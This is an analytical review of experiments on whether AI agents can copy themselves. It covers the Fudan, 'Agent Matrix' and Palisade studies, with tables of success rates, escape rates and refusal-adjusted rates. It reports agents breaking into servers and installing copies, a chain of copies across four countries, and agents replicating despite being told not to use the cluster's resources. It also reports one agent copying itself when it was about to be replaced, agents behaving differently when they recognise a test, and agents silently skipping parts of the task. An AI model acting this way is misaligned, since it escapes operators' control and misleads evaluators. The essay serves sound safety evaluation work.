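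In a fault tree, renting a machine, breaking into one and receiving one from an accomplice would be joined by "or", since any of them is enough. Failure at one therefore rules out very little. Getting the copy to run would be joined to obtaining a machine by "and", because every route requires it, so failure there can rule out replication. A model's failure to install and start a copy is thus much better evidence of safety than its failure to forge an identity card. Even installation has an exception under looser definitions of replication. In the main Toronto experiments, for example, the worm copied only its harness.

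The inference also requires that a failed test reflects a real inability. Ten failures in a row do not establish this, because an agent that succeeds in 26 percent of attempts will still fail all ten in about one of every 20 such tests. METR's agents had only one attempt at each task. Some RepliBench runs failed because the model submitted an incomplete solution or stopped early despite instructions not to, and a different harness might have prevented that. An inability argument is safest when the agent fails many times, despite serious elicitation effort, at a step that every known route requires. It stops being valid when a better model or harness appears.

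In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of models available up to mid-2025 and counted RepliBench as evidence against autonomous replication. They judged that it measures the intended skills reasonably well but were more cautious about its coverage and how far its results apply outside the laboratory. They counted another study, which tested fewer but more complete scenarios, as evidence for autonomous replication. Under their rules the two results conflicted, and they rated the overall evidence "speculative", their weakest rating.

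That rating overstates the disagreement. A model can fail an identity check and still copy itself onto a machine it already has access to, so both studies can be right about the same model. Uuk and colleagues call the studies complementary, one testing breadth and the other depth. More usefully, they find that neither study tested sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles, and that a substantial gap remains between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic conditions.

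### Why passing every part would not be enough

The opposite inference, that a model that succeeds at every part will succeed at the whole task, is even weaker. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explicitly warns that a model with a perfect RepliBench score might still be unable to replicate. Air and colleagues point out that nobody had tested RepliBench's skills together in a single run.

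An agent's chance of replicating depends partly on whether it can retry failed steps, which component scores do not measure. Suppose replication takes four steps, and an agent has a pass@10 score of 99 percent on each. It needs to succeed in only 37 percent of attempts to reach that score. If it gets a single attempt at each step, and success at one step does not affect the next, it will complete all four less than 2 percent of the time. If it gets up to ten attempts at each step, it will complete all four about 96 percent of the time.

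An agent that passes every component test might still fail the full task. In a component test, the testers prepare the machine, supply whatever earlier steps should have produced, and tell the agent what to do next. In a full run, the agent starts each step with the results of the previous one, including any mistakes it has not noticed. For example, it might copy an incomplete set of weights, discover the problem only when the model will not start, and then have to work out which earlier step went wrong. Separate tests of copying and installation might not measure that skill. The agent also has to remember its goal through a much longer task. In the real world it must avoid detection throughout, while each component task may be too short for detection to matter.

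The Anthropic experiments provide direct evidence of this gap. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step in a simulated network of eight machines. The task was easier than real replication in one important respect, because the machines required no login, but the smaller models still failed to combine the steps.

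Multiplying component scores can also give too low an estimate. When small models in the same research left notes for later copies, their success rate at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones. Assuming the first generation's rate at every hop would have underestimated how far the chain could go. An agent can also go back and repair an earlier step, which a product of success rates does not account for. Separate tests do not measure how much carried-over errors lower the chance of completing the whole task, or how much learning and repair raise it.

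## Tests in which the agent already has access to the target

Unlike component scores, an end-to-end test can show whether an agent can combine the steps of replication. In some of the earliest end-to-end tests, researchers at Fudan University gave the agent access to the target, so it didn't have to break in and only had to copy itself and start the copy.

### The Fudan experiments

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They told each agent to make a running copy of itself on the local device, then did not intervene. Qwen produced a working copy in nine of ten runs and Llama in five of ten, and neither model ever refused.

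Pan and colleagues first got an agent to copy itself from one computer to another over a local network, using compressed versions of the models. For safety, they then moved the ten repeat runs onto a single isolated machine, the "local device". The published rates of 90 and 50 percent therefore describe an agent starting a second copy of itself on the computer where it was already running.

Some of the failures were basic. In three runs the Llama agent lacked the knowledge needed to replicate. It sometimes left out the running model that a copy needs, or started a dummy server and treated that as the model. Another agent ended its run by shutting down its own model server, which it had treated as a possible obstacle to the new one.

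The group's next study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), was larger and set a harder task. The researchers tested 32 open-weight models with between 1.7 and 123 billion parameters, ten times each. The agent started in one container and had to copy itself to another on the same server. To get the second container, it had to log in to a simplified imitation of a cloud provider's service, using login details included in the instruction. The researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the list of packages to install, so the agent also had to notice what was missing. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes. A run counted as a success if the model and the harness were both running in the second container and the copy answered a greeting.

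Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. Qwen2.5-32B and a version of Mistral Large did best, with seven successes in ten runs, and a Qwen model with only 14 billion parameters managed three. Models that scored higher on LiveBench, a broad test of language models' general ability, tended to succeed more often (the correlation was 0.69), and no model with an average score below 39 succeeded.

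With only ten runs per model, a model that succeeds in seven could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Counting every model that succeeded at least once is also generous, as pass@10 is, because a single success in ten runs is enough. The paper also gives the number of successful systems as 11 in some places and nine in others. These problems don't cast much doubt on the main finding, because even one working copy shows that a model can copy itself.

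### What remains once the agent has access

Most of the remaining work is ordinary system administration. The agent has to find its own files, move them, install the missing software and start two programs with the right settings. The folder it had to copy already contained scripts for starting both programs, but nobody told the agent which scripts to run or in what order. Pan and colleagues suggest that models learned how to do much of this from code and tutorials about building AI agents posted online since ChatGPT's release.

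The task was still hard enough that 21 of the 32 models never completed it. Every way of replicating requires this step, so a model's inability to do it would have been the best evidence of safety. Some models that anyone could download in 2024 could already do it, at least on a machine that someone had prepared for them.

The researchers made the target less convenient for one model, Qwen2.5-72B, to see how much the preparation mattered. They removed basic software, occupied the network ports that the copy needed, or left too little disk space. The agent succeeded at least once under each condition, in some cases by stopping other programs or deleting files that were already on the target. The paper gives no success rates for these conditions, so it is unclear how often the agent could adapt.

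### Why developers had reached a different conclusion

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently tested their own models, including o1, o3-mini and Gemini 1.0, and judged the risk of self-replication to be low. Pan and colleagues argue that the developers had not elicited their models' full capabilities. The harness Pan and colleagues used made the model plan in more detail than the harnesses the developers had described, and they note that the developers had not published theirs in full.

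Weak elicitation may be part of the explanation, but the comparison cannot establish this, because the tasks differed and nobody ran the same model through both sets of tests. Pan and colleagues left out o1 and Gemini because a copy of an agent based on either would still depend on the developer's servers.

The developers' installation tasks were also less convenient for the agent. Google DeepMind asked agents to install Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on a rented server, and OpenAI asked them to set up the same model in a container. In the Fudan experiments, the agent copied a folder that already worked on one machine. But the Fudan agent had to copy and start its harness as well as a model, which OpenAI's tasks did not require.

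OpenAI was stricter about what counted as a pass. Its staff read through the apparently successful runs and rejected them because the agents had left out major parts of the task without saying so, for example by using an easier model than the one requested. A test that only checks whether something answers a greeting could miss this kind of substitution.

But most of the disagreement comes from what each side meant by the "red line" in the 2024 paper's title. A model would reach OpenAI's Critical level if it could survive and replicate profitably in the wild, get its own weights out past current security, or do AI research entirely by itself. Pan and colleagues' agents did not earn money or get past real security, no one tried to stop them, and the experiments did not test AI research. So OpenAI could be right that o1 was well short of the Critical threshold even if a weaker model could copy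 itself between two containers, as Pan and colleagues reported.

### Objections to the Fudan results

An obvious objection is that the researchers gave the agent access to the target machine. Pan and colleagues reply that gaining access to a machine and replicating onto it are separate skills, and that real agents may not need the first. People increasingly give agents access to other computers, for instance to manage servers, and an agent may come across login details while reading files. This is a good defence of the test as a measure of one capability, but a weaker defence of the 2024 paper's warning that AI systems could "form an AI species", because whoever owns the second machine can still switch it off.

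Critics can also object that the agent only did what it was told. The researchers answer that a malicious person could give the same instruction, which is true and enough to justify the test. They also describe a case of replication "without explicit instructions". They gave Qwen2.5-72B a file announcing that a new version would replace it, and asked it to analyse the file and try to keep the system running and its processes intact during the upgrade. The agent copied itself to another machine.

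This case is much weaker evidence than the description suggests. It is a single run, and the researchers had asked for continuity. The file also gave the old system's self-replication risk as the reason for the upgrade, which exposed the model to the idea. A human administrator with the same instruction might well have set up a second copy. The run shows that a model can arrive at replication as a means to a goal someone else set, but it is not evidence that the model wanted to survive.

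### Agents under pressure: the "Agent Matrix" study

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory studied uninstructed replication more systematically in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. They put agents in charge of a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines on which the Kubernetes software starts, stops and replaces containers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the same laboratory, describes a similar earlier experiment. In both, the instructions never mentioned replication, and the researchers watched whether the agent replicated anyway.

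In one scenario, the service receives more requests than it can handle, and the agent has to bring its response time back to a healthy level. In the other, an automatic process keeps removing copies of the service to save resources, and the agent has to keep the service available. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with 21 set-ups. These covered 18 models, three of which they tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

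The researchers recorded how often the agent started at least one copy and how often it made more copies than the task needed (the "overuse rate"). In the first scenario, three copies were enough. In the second, they also recorded whether the agent created a separate group of at least three copies that the automatic process would not remove (an "escape").

| Model | High demand: started a copy | High demand: overuse | Copies removed: started a copy | Copies removed: overuse | Copies removed: escape |
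|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 10% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 21 set-ups | 75% | 34% | 62% | 32% | 12% |

Claude Sonnet 4 never overused resources when demand was high but did so in nine of ten runs when its copies were disappearing. Qwen2.5-72B showed the reverse pattern. A model's score in one scenario therefore poorly predicted its score in the other, so "tendency to replicate" may not be a single trait that one test can measure.

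Zhang and colleagues also reworded the high-demand scenario for four of the models. When they told agents not to consume any of the cluster's resources, o4-mini's replication rate fell from 90 to 20 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 100 to 0 percent. Qwen3-32B without reasoning still replicated in nine of ten runs. According to the paper's text, the Claude models stopped replicating altogether, but the paper's table shows Claude Sonnet 4 replicating in every run.

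The researchers then added a warning that the agent would be shut down and replaced if it failed. The replication rate of o4-mini rose only from two runs in ten to three, which could easily be chance, and the other three models' rates did not change. The researchers nonetheless describe o4-mini's response as a concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake.

### Is this the behaviour people fear?

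Companies routinely use simple software, with no AI involved, to start more copies of a busy service automatically. In the high-demand scenario, the agent had permission to start copies, and doing so was the expected solution. It could ask Kubernetes for more copies, whereas Pan and colleagues' agents had to carry out the copying themselves. For closed models such as Claude, the new copies contained only the harness and its settings, and all used the same model on the developer's servers.

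People fear an agent that makes copies its operators do not want and cannot easily remove. Overuse is meant to capture unwanted copying, but it also captures poor judgment. The instruction did not say that three copies were enough. In one run that the researchers present as overuse, Qwen3-8B picked the wrong service and asked for ten copies of it, so the extra copies were not copies of the agent. Models usually overused less when they reasoned first. In a sample of this reasoning, Qwen3-8B considers that the new copies may not be ready yet and decides to check before adding more. An agent that overshoots because it did not wait for a reading to update is not trying to escape, though it can do real damage to a company's systems.

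The scenario with disappearing copies comes closer, because somebody has decided to reduce the service and an agent that sets up a separate group of copies is working around that decision. Yet the agent's instruction makes keeping the service continuously available its primary mission and requires it to take appropriate measures if copies disappear. The operators' wishes therefore conflict, and the instruction gives priority to keeping the service available. The researchers score an escape as completing the task, and then count any excess copies as risk.

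The study's best evidence of unwanted replication therefore comes from the tests in which agents made copies after being told not to use the cluster's resources. Those agents disobeyed the restriction, or at least failed to understand it. Even so, the copies stayed inside the cluster, where an operator could see and delete them.

Zhang and colleagues defend their simplified scenarios by comparing them to crash tests, which are useful even though no real accident looks exactly like them. They add that large companies restrict what an agent may do on a cluster, but many individual developers do not. Both points are reasonable if the aim is to predict which agents will waste resources or destabilise a system. These points give weaker support to the paper's claim that over half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency toward "uncontrolled self-replication".

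### Instructed success and uninstructed attempts

Pan and colleagues' 70 percent is a success rate among agents that had been told to replicate, so it measures capability. An attempt rate, the share of uninstructed runs in which an agent tries, measures propensity. How often an agent would actually replicate unasked depends on both:

chance of uninstructed replication = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

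Suppose one agent succeeds in 70 percent of instructed runs but tries to replicate in only one of every 1,000 uninstructed runs, while a second succeeds in only 1 percent of instructed runs but tries in half of uninstructed ones. If uninstructed attempts succeed as often as instructed ones, the first agent will replicate about seven times in 10,000 uninstructed runs and the second about 50 times. A test of instructed success would rank the first agent as far more dangerous. That ranking is correct for the risk that someone uses an agent to build a worm, but the second agent poses the greater risk of spreading on its own.

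Even with both numbers, multiplying them may give a misleading result. Pan and colleagues gave their agents a target and its login details. An agent acting on its own initiative might have to find both, so its attempts could fail more often. Alternatively, it might try only when it noticed an easy opportunity, and then succeed more often than in the test.

An attempt rate also depends on the situations in which testers place the model. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, studied "unsanctioned" behaviour, such as hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. They typically saw none in their first scenarios, so they altered the scenarios until some appeared. Because the resulting rate partly reflects those changes, it does not measure how often the behaviour would occur in normal use.

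They therefore compare rates between versions of a scenario that differ in one respect, such as whether the AI's goals conflict with those of the people it works for. Across 23 models, 11 scenarios and more than 600,000 runs, stated goals and goal conflicts consistently increased unsanctioned behaviour. It made little difference whether the behaviour would have achieved anything, which is some evidence that the models were not carefully pursuing an outcome. None of the scenarios tests replication. In the closest one, an AI acting as a security analyst can fail to report that a model has copied itself out.

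This method is vulnerable to what the researchers call circular analysis. If testers adjust a scenario involving a threat of shutdown until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat, they may see less misbehaviour. Some of that drop would have occurred anyway, because they had picked the version in which the model happened to behave worst. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by trying out their adjustments on randomly chosen models and versions. A test of whether threats make agents replicate would need a similar precaution, and far more than ten runs per version.

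### AISI's finding of no spontaneous attempts

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. In the "Agent Matrix" study, agents made copies without a request in most runs. These findings are compatible because the two groups were looking for different things. An agent that enlarges a service it has been told to maintain has made copies without an explicit prompt, but few people would call that a spontaneous attempt to evade control.

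The finding is good evidence that spontaneous replication was not common in AISI's tests, but much weaker evidence that it never happens. AISI does not say how many runs gave a model both a reason and an opportunity to replicate, and the strength of the evidence depends on that number. If a behaviour never appears in 1,000 suitable runs, its true rate is probably below about three in 1,000. Even then, a model that runs a million times a day could make up to 3,000 attempts daily. The finding also covers only models released up to October 2025, and it came before the July 2026 test in which AISI found agents taking unsanctioned action against real people.

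### When a model recognises the test

An attempt rate is also hard to interpret if the model can tell that it is in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of tests and real use and asked which was which. Given a random record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model in each closed family did best. Because the researchers asked directly, these figures are closer to an upper limit on recognition than to a measure of how often models consider unprompted whether they are in a test.

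A model that recognizes a test could make fewer attempts if it behaves well because it expects to be watched. Anthropic found some evidence of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), when researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to mention being tested, it was in some cases more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. Such a model might ignore an easy route to another machine during a test but take it elsewhere.

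Recognising a test could also raise the rate. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has realised that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may misbehave to give safety researchers the interesting result they seem to want. Models told that they were talking to real users still classified 15 to 55 percent of conversations as tests, and text in the style of an AI researcher made them more suspicious. If models often suspect a test and misbehave anyway, fear of being caught cannot fully explain how they act, though Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a scheming model might not act on every suspicion. The reference to self-replication risk in Pan and colleagues' upgrade file is the sort of cue that could raise or lower the rate.

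Researchers do not yet agree on how large these effects are. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another, on open-weight reasoning models, in which doing so made little difference to their answers. If testers discard the runs in which a model mentions a test, they may still keep runs in which it recognised the test without mentioning it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

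Comparing two versions of a scenario helps only if the model is equally suspicious of both, and it may not be. Järviniemi and colleagues found that a conflict of goals made the Claude 4.5 models more likely both to behave in unsanctioned ways and to mention being tested, which they already did more often than the other models checked. If a threat of shutdown made an agent more likely to replicate, testers would therefore have to ask whether it was responding to the threat or to a suspicion that the threat was invented.

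## Tests in which the agent must first break in

In the second Fudan study, the agent's instructions included the login details for the target container, but in Palisade's test of May 2026, the agent had to get such details by breaking in. Air and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could do everything from finding a weakness to starting a working copy in a single run, and whether that copy could then do the same to another machine. Other groups had tested hacking and copying separately, but as far as the Palisade researchers know, nobody before them had shown a model doing both.

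### The task and its eight milestones

The researchers tested ten models: four of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, three releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They told each agent to take control of a particular machine and get a model and harness running on it, then left the agent to work alone.

The researchers wrote four web applications to run on the targets, each with a different class of weakness common in real software. One had a faulty login check, and another had broken access control, which lets ordinary users reach pages meant for administrators. The other two had injection flaws, which make an application run part of a visitor's input as a command. The agent had the application's address but no information about the weakness. The headline success rates come from first-hop runs, which for every model were against the application with the faulty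 login check. The other three applications served as targets for later hops.

Air and colleagues logged eight milestones in each run. The first four cover the break-in, in which the agent finds the application, obtains login details for the machine, logs in and gains administrator control. In the other four, it finds the model's files, gets the weights onto the target, starts the inference server and receives an answer from the new copy. A run counted as a success if it reached the eighth milestone, whether or not the copy went on to attack anything.

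The study includes more than 1,000 runs, nearly half of which tested copies at a second or third hop. The percentages in the table below cover only the 428 first-hop runs in which the agent did not refuse the task, and some models refused often.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the target | Got the weights onto it | Started the inference server | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
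| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 1 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 (33%) |

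### Most of the improvement came after the break-in

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.5 that November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so its models' success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in about nine months. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5, in August 2025, to 33 percent with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. The numbers of runs are small, so these rates are imprecise. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, and its true success rate could be anywhere from about 65 to 90 percent. Even 65 percent is far above any plausible rate for the two earlier Opus models, which faced the same target.

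Better hacking can explain almost none of the rise on this target, although the researchers say the rise closely tracks improvements in hacking and coding, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Opus 4 took control of the machine in every run, and GPT-5 did so in 45 of 47. The six Claude and GPT models failed in 228 runs, and in 215 of those the agent had already broken in. The newer models succeeded more often because they were better at moving a very large set of files and getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine.

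The Claude models' progress showed in the intermediate milestones before it showed in their success rate. Opus 4 usually got stuck moving the weights. Opus 4.5 moved them in 32 of 37 runs and started the inference server in 26, but in 20 of those 26 the copy never answered. The success rate rose from 6 to 16 percent, which could easily be chance, so someone who looked only at that rate might have been surprised by Opus 4.6's results three months later. GPT-5.1, by contrast, moved the weights in a smaller share of runs than GPT-5 had, yet its successor GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of its runs. A model that makes no progress on the milestones may therefore still have a much better successor.

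Of the Qwen models' 122 failed runs, 59 ended before the agent had control of the target and 63 after. Their runs had an extra step, in which the agent that broke in had to start a second agent to do the copying. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target in 30 runs, and in half of those the second agent never started.

The small Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both succeeded in 33 percent of runs, a match that Air and colleagues emphasise. This is poor evidence that the two models are equally good at replication, because they failed at different stages and had different models to install. GPT-5.4 nearly always broke in, but then failed in 22 of 34 runs, usually because it could not start the inference server. Qwen3.6-27B broke in during only 28 of 48 runs, but went on to succeed in 16 of those 28. It also had an easier installation, because it was copying its own weights, which run on one processor,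 while GPT-5.4 had to install the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, which needs two.

The Fudan agents had access from the start, so their results are best compared with Palisade's success rate among runs in which the agent broke in. That rate is 57 percent for Qwen3.6-27B and 30 percent for Qwen3.5-122B, against 70 percent for the older Qwen2.5-32B in the Fudan test. The newer models probably did worse because their task was harder, not because they are worse at copying. The Fudan agents had ready-made start scripts, whereas Palisade's had to work out more of the installation themselves, and Palisade's Qwen agents also had to hand over to a second agent. Opus 4.6, which had no such handover, succeeded in 83 percent of the runs in which it broke in.

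### Claude and GPT copied Qwen

Only the Qwen models copied themselves; the agents based on Claude and GPT installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Min (2026) explains this in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, but the title makes the 81 percent figure for Opus 4.6 easy to misread, because that model did not copy itself in any run. The highest success rate for a model that did copy itself is 33 percent.

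The substitution leaves out stealing the weights from the developer's servers, which may be the hardest part for these models. Because Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights, the agents could also download them instead of copying them from the starting machine, and Opus 4.6 did so most often. Claude's weights are not on any public site, so an agent trying to copy Claude would have to transfer every file itself.

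The researchers included Claude and GPT to estimate an upper bound on how well open-weight models will do as they approach the level of today's best closed ones. The results are useful for this, though "upper bound" is the wrong term, since open-weight models could eventually become better than Opus 4.6. The estimate also assumes that an open-weight model as capable as Opus 4.6 would be no harder to install than Qwen3.5-122B. A much larger model would have more data to copy and fewer machines it could run on.

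The substitution matters even more for predictions of spread. Palisade published an online simulator that uses the measured success rates and copying times and assumes the agents never run out of targets. The Decoder reports that Opus produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours in this simulation. A simple calculation gives almost the same number. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81 percent of the time, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.81 in each of the 16 rounds that fit in 12 hours, and 1.81^16 is about 13,300.

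But the copies Claude made in the experiment ran Qwen. If the original Opus agent kept succeeding 81 percent of the time and each copy succeeded at Qwen3.5-122B's rate of 19 percent, there would be about 65 copies after 12 hours. The copies could keep Opus's success rate if their harnesses continued to use Claude over the internet, but then Anthropic could stop all of them by closing the account. The researchers describe the 13,000 as an upper limit rather than a realistic forecast. Even as an upper limit, it applies to a model that can copy itself as well as Opus 4.6 copied Qwen, and the study did not test such a model.

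### A chain across four countries

To find out whether copies could keep replicating without help, the researchers gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B, running on a rented machine in Canada. The agent broke into a machine in the United States, copied its weights, harness and prompt there, and started a new agent. That agent did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland then broke into one in India. Each target had a different class of weakness. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, a little under an hour each. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have attacked another target.

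In most of the container experiments, the researchers launched each new hop themselves, so a copy that answered a test question might still have been unable to do anything as demanding as another break-in. The four-country chain answers that doubt, because every agent after the first was installed by another agent, and two of those installed agents went on to replicate.

The agent crossed borders as easily as it moved between machines in the same region. According to The Decoder, the researchers think shutting down a rogue agent that had spread this way would be a jurisdictional nightmare. A police force that could order a hosting company in Finland to switch off a machine would need help from three other countries to remove the remaining copies.

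However, this single chain shows only that three hops in a row are possible. In the container experiments, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in fewer than 10 percent of second-hop and third-hop runs, so most chains there would have ended early. The researchers also chose and rented all four machines, so no agent had to find its next target.

### How much the targets helped

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were easier than real ones. Each target had one planted weakness, suitable hardware and no defences, and the researchers named it in the prompt to keep the agent to designated machines. Without defences, Palisade's agents could make as many mistakes as time allowed, whereas on a real network each failed attempt might alert someone.

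The stored login details may have helped the agents most. Once an agent had exploited the weakness, it could read the username and password for an account with administrator rights on the machine itself. An attacker who breaks into a real web application usually has to find a further route to the underlying operating system. Little of this work remained in Palisade's test, where agents gained administrator control in 356 of the 366 first-hop runs in which they obtained the login details. A test with a harder route to the operating system might have revealed differences among the Claude and GPT models during the break-in, where they all did almost equally well.

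The researchers reply that their main contribution is the replication that follows a successful break-in, not the break-in itself. This is a good answer for the replication steps, because moving 119 gigabytes and starting a model server is much the same job however the agent got in. The results for those steps should carry over fairly well to any undefended machine with the right hardware. But Palisade's test differs from earlier ones mainly because it includes the break-in, which is its least realistic part, and the success rate for the whole task depends on the break-in as well as the replication.

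They also argue that hacking ability is advancing independently, so the use of easy targets matters less over time. They cite the security company AISLE's finding that small open-weight models with well-engineered harnesses can match the best closed models on some offensive tasks. Results published later in 2026 support this argument, since OpenAI's Astra models got through Zero Energy, the cyber range with no planted route. Those models did not have to copy anything, but their success makes it less likely that realistic defences would stop every agent at the first step.

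### How much the set-up held the agents back

The study may also have understated the agents' abilities in other ways. The researchers used untuned, general-purpose harnesses and averaged the published rates over several wordings of the instruction, so a model's rate with its best wording could be higher.

Some agents reached the limit of their context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. A long task can exceed it because the context includes the model's own commands and everything the computer returns. The researchers therefore split the Qwen runs between two agents. They write that when a run failed after the second agent had started, the usual cause was a full context or a file transfer that timed out, "rather than capability limits".

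This is only a partial explanation. Qwen3.5-122B failed in 21 of the 30 first-hop runs in which it took control of the target, and the second agent had started in only six of those 21. A full context is also probably a capability limit, since an agent that runs out of context halfway through an installation has failed and would fail in the same way outside the laboratory. The researchers can fairly say that the model might have succeeded with a different harness, but not that the agent they tested was able to do the task.

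Such understatement could be much larger for Qwen than for Claude. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of its runs, so better preparation could add at most 19 percentage points on this target, while Qwen3.5-122B could gain four times as much. In judging how the agents would do on defended networks, the ease of the targets probably matters more than anything that held the agents back. The Decoder reports that the researchers expect hardened defences to stop most attempts immediately. Such defences could lower Opus's rate by more than any harness could raise it.

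### Reactions from outside experts

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence describes the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks that anyone who has studied malware would recognise. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School calls the agent "more a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling".

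Neither comment contradicts the paper, which measures capability and does not suggest that the models wanted to spread. But "a worm with a planner" understates the change. A conventional worm can use only the weaknesses its author prepared it for. Palisade's agents had to find each weakness themselves, and in the four-country chain they found three different ones with the same prompt. Casanova-Mazet does think the speed of improvement is new, and points to the rise from 6 to 81 percent.

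The experts' main practical objection is the models' size. Copying hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic, and Watkins does not think a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could currently replicate at all, because it needs too many resources. Air and colleagues anticipated the point about traffic. They agree that defenders could look for large transfers, busy processors and new model servers, but note that all of these are routine at organisations that work with AI. Their agents also moved the files in several ways and configured each copy differently, so defenders would have no fixed pattern to search for. Each copy took at most an hour, whereas the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, according to figures the researchers cite from the security company Mandiant.

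The ten-day figure may overstate how long a self-copying agent would go unnoticed, because it covers intrusions of every kind, including many by people who take care to stay hidden. An agent that fills a disk and keeps an expensive processor busy is much more conspicuous, at least to whoever normally uses that processor. Detection might still take longer than the hour a copy needs to make another. But outside the laboratory, finding the next suitable machine is probably the slow part, and a company that noticed the agent within a day would leave it far less time to search.

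Watkins worries more about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks than about a model roaming the internet on its own. For now, he considers self-replication less urgent than ransomware or stolen passwords. Air and colleagues also see fewer barriers to deliberate release than to a rogue agent, and differ from him mostly in how long they expect the barriers to last. They argue that consumer graphics cards can already run Qwen3.6-27B, but they tested it on a data-centre processor, so its success rate on a consumer card is unknown.

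Anthropic's experiments with small models, published in October 2026, also bear on Watkins's objection about size. Zhou and Freeman think small models may be only months away from being able to replicate across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They expect such a population to take days to double, far longer than the roughly one hour each hop took in Palisade's chain. But Anthropic tested replication with little to break into, whereas Palisade tested a break-in followed by replication on hardware that few people own. To overcome Watkins's objection, a model would have to be small enough to run on cheap devices and good enough at hacking to get into them, and neither study tested both at once.

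## How counting rules change the reported rate

A success rate depends on which runs the testers count, what they accept as a success and how many runs they made. Air and colleagues published enough of their counts to recalculate the results of Palisade's break-in test under different choices. An appendix to their paper gives the rates with refusals included. The other recalculated figures below are not in the paper and come from applying different rules to its counts.

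### Refusals in the denominator

Palisade's headline rates leave out refusals. Counting them as failures leaves the number of successes unchanged but increases the number of runs.

| Model | Successes | Runs without a refusal | All runs | Rate without refusals | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 36 | 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 37 | 43 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 36 | 40 | 81% | 73% |
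| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 36 | 82 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 | 47 | 124 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 31 | 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 48 | 59 | 33% | 27% |

The other three models never succeeded, so they score zero under either rule. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 no longer tie, and Qwen3.5-122B drops from fourth place to sixth, behind a smaller Qwen model that never refused. Claude's improvement is almost unchanged, from 6 to 73 percent. For OpenAI's models, the rise "from 0% to 33%" that an outside expert quoted to Live Science becomes 0 to 15 percent.

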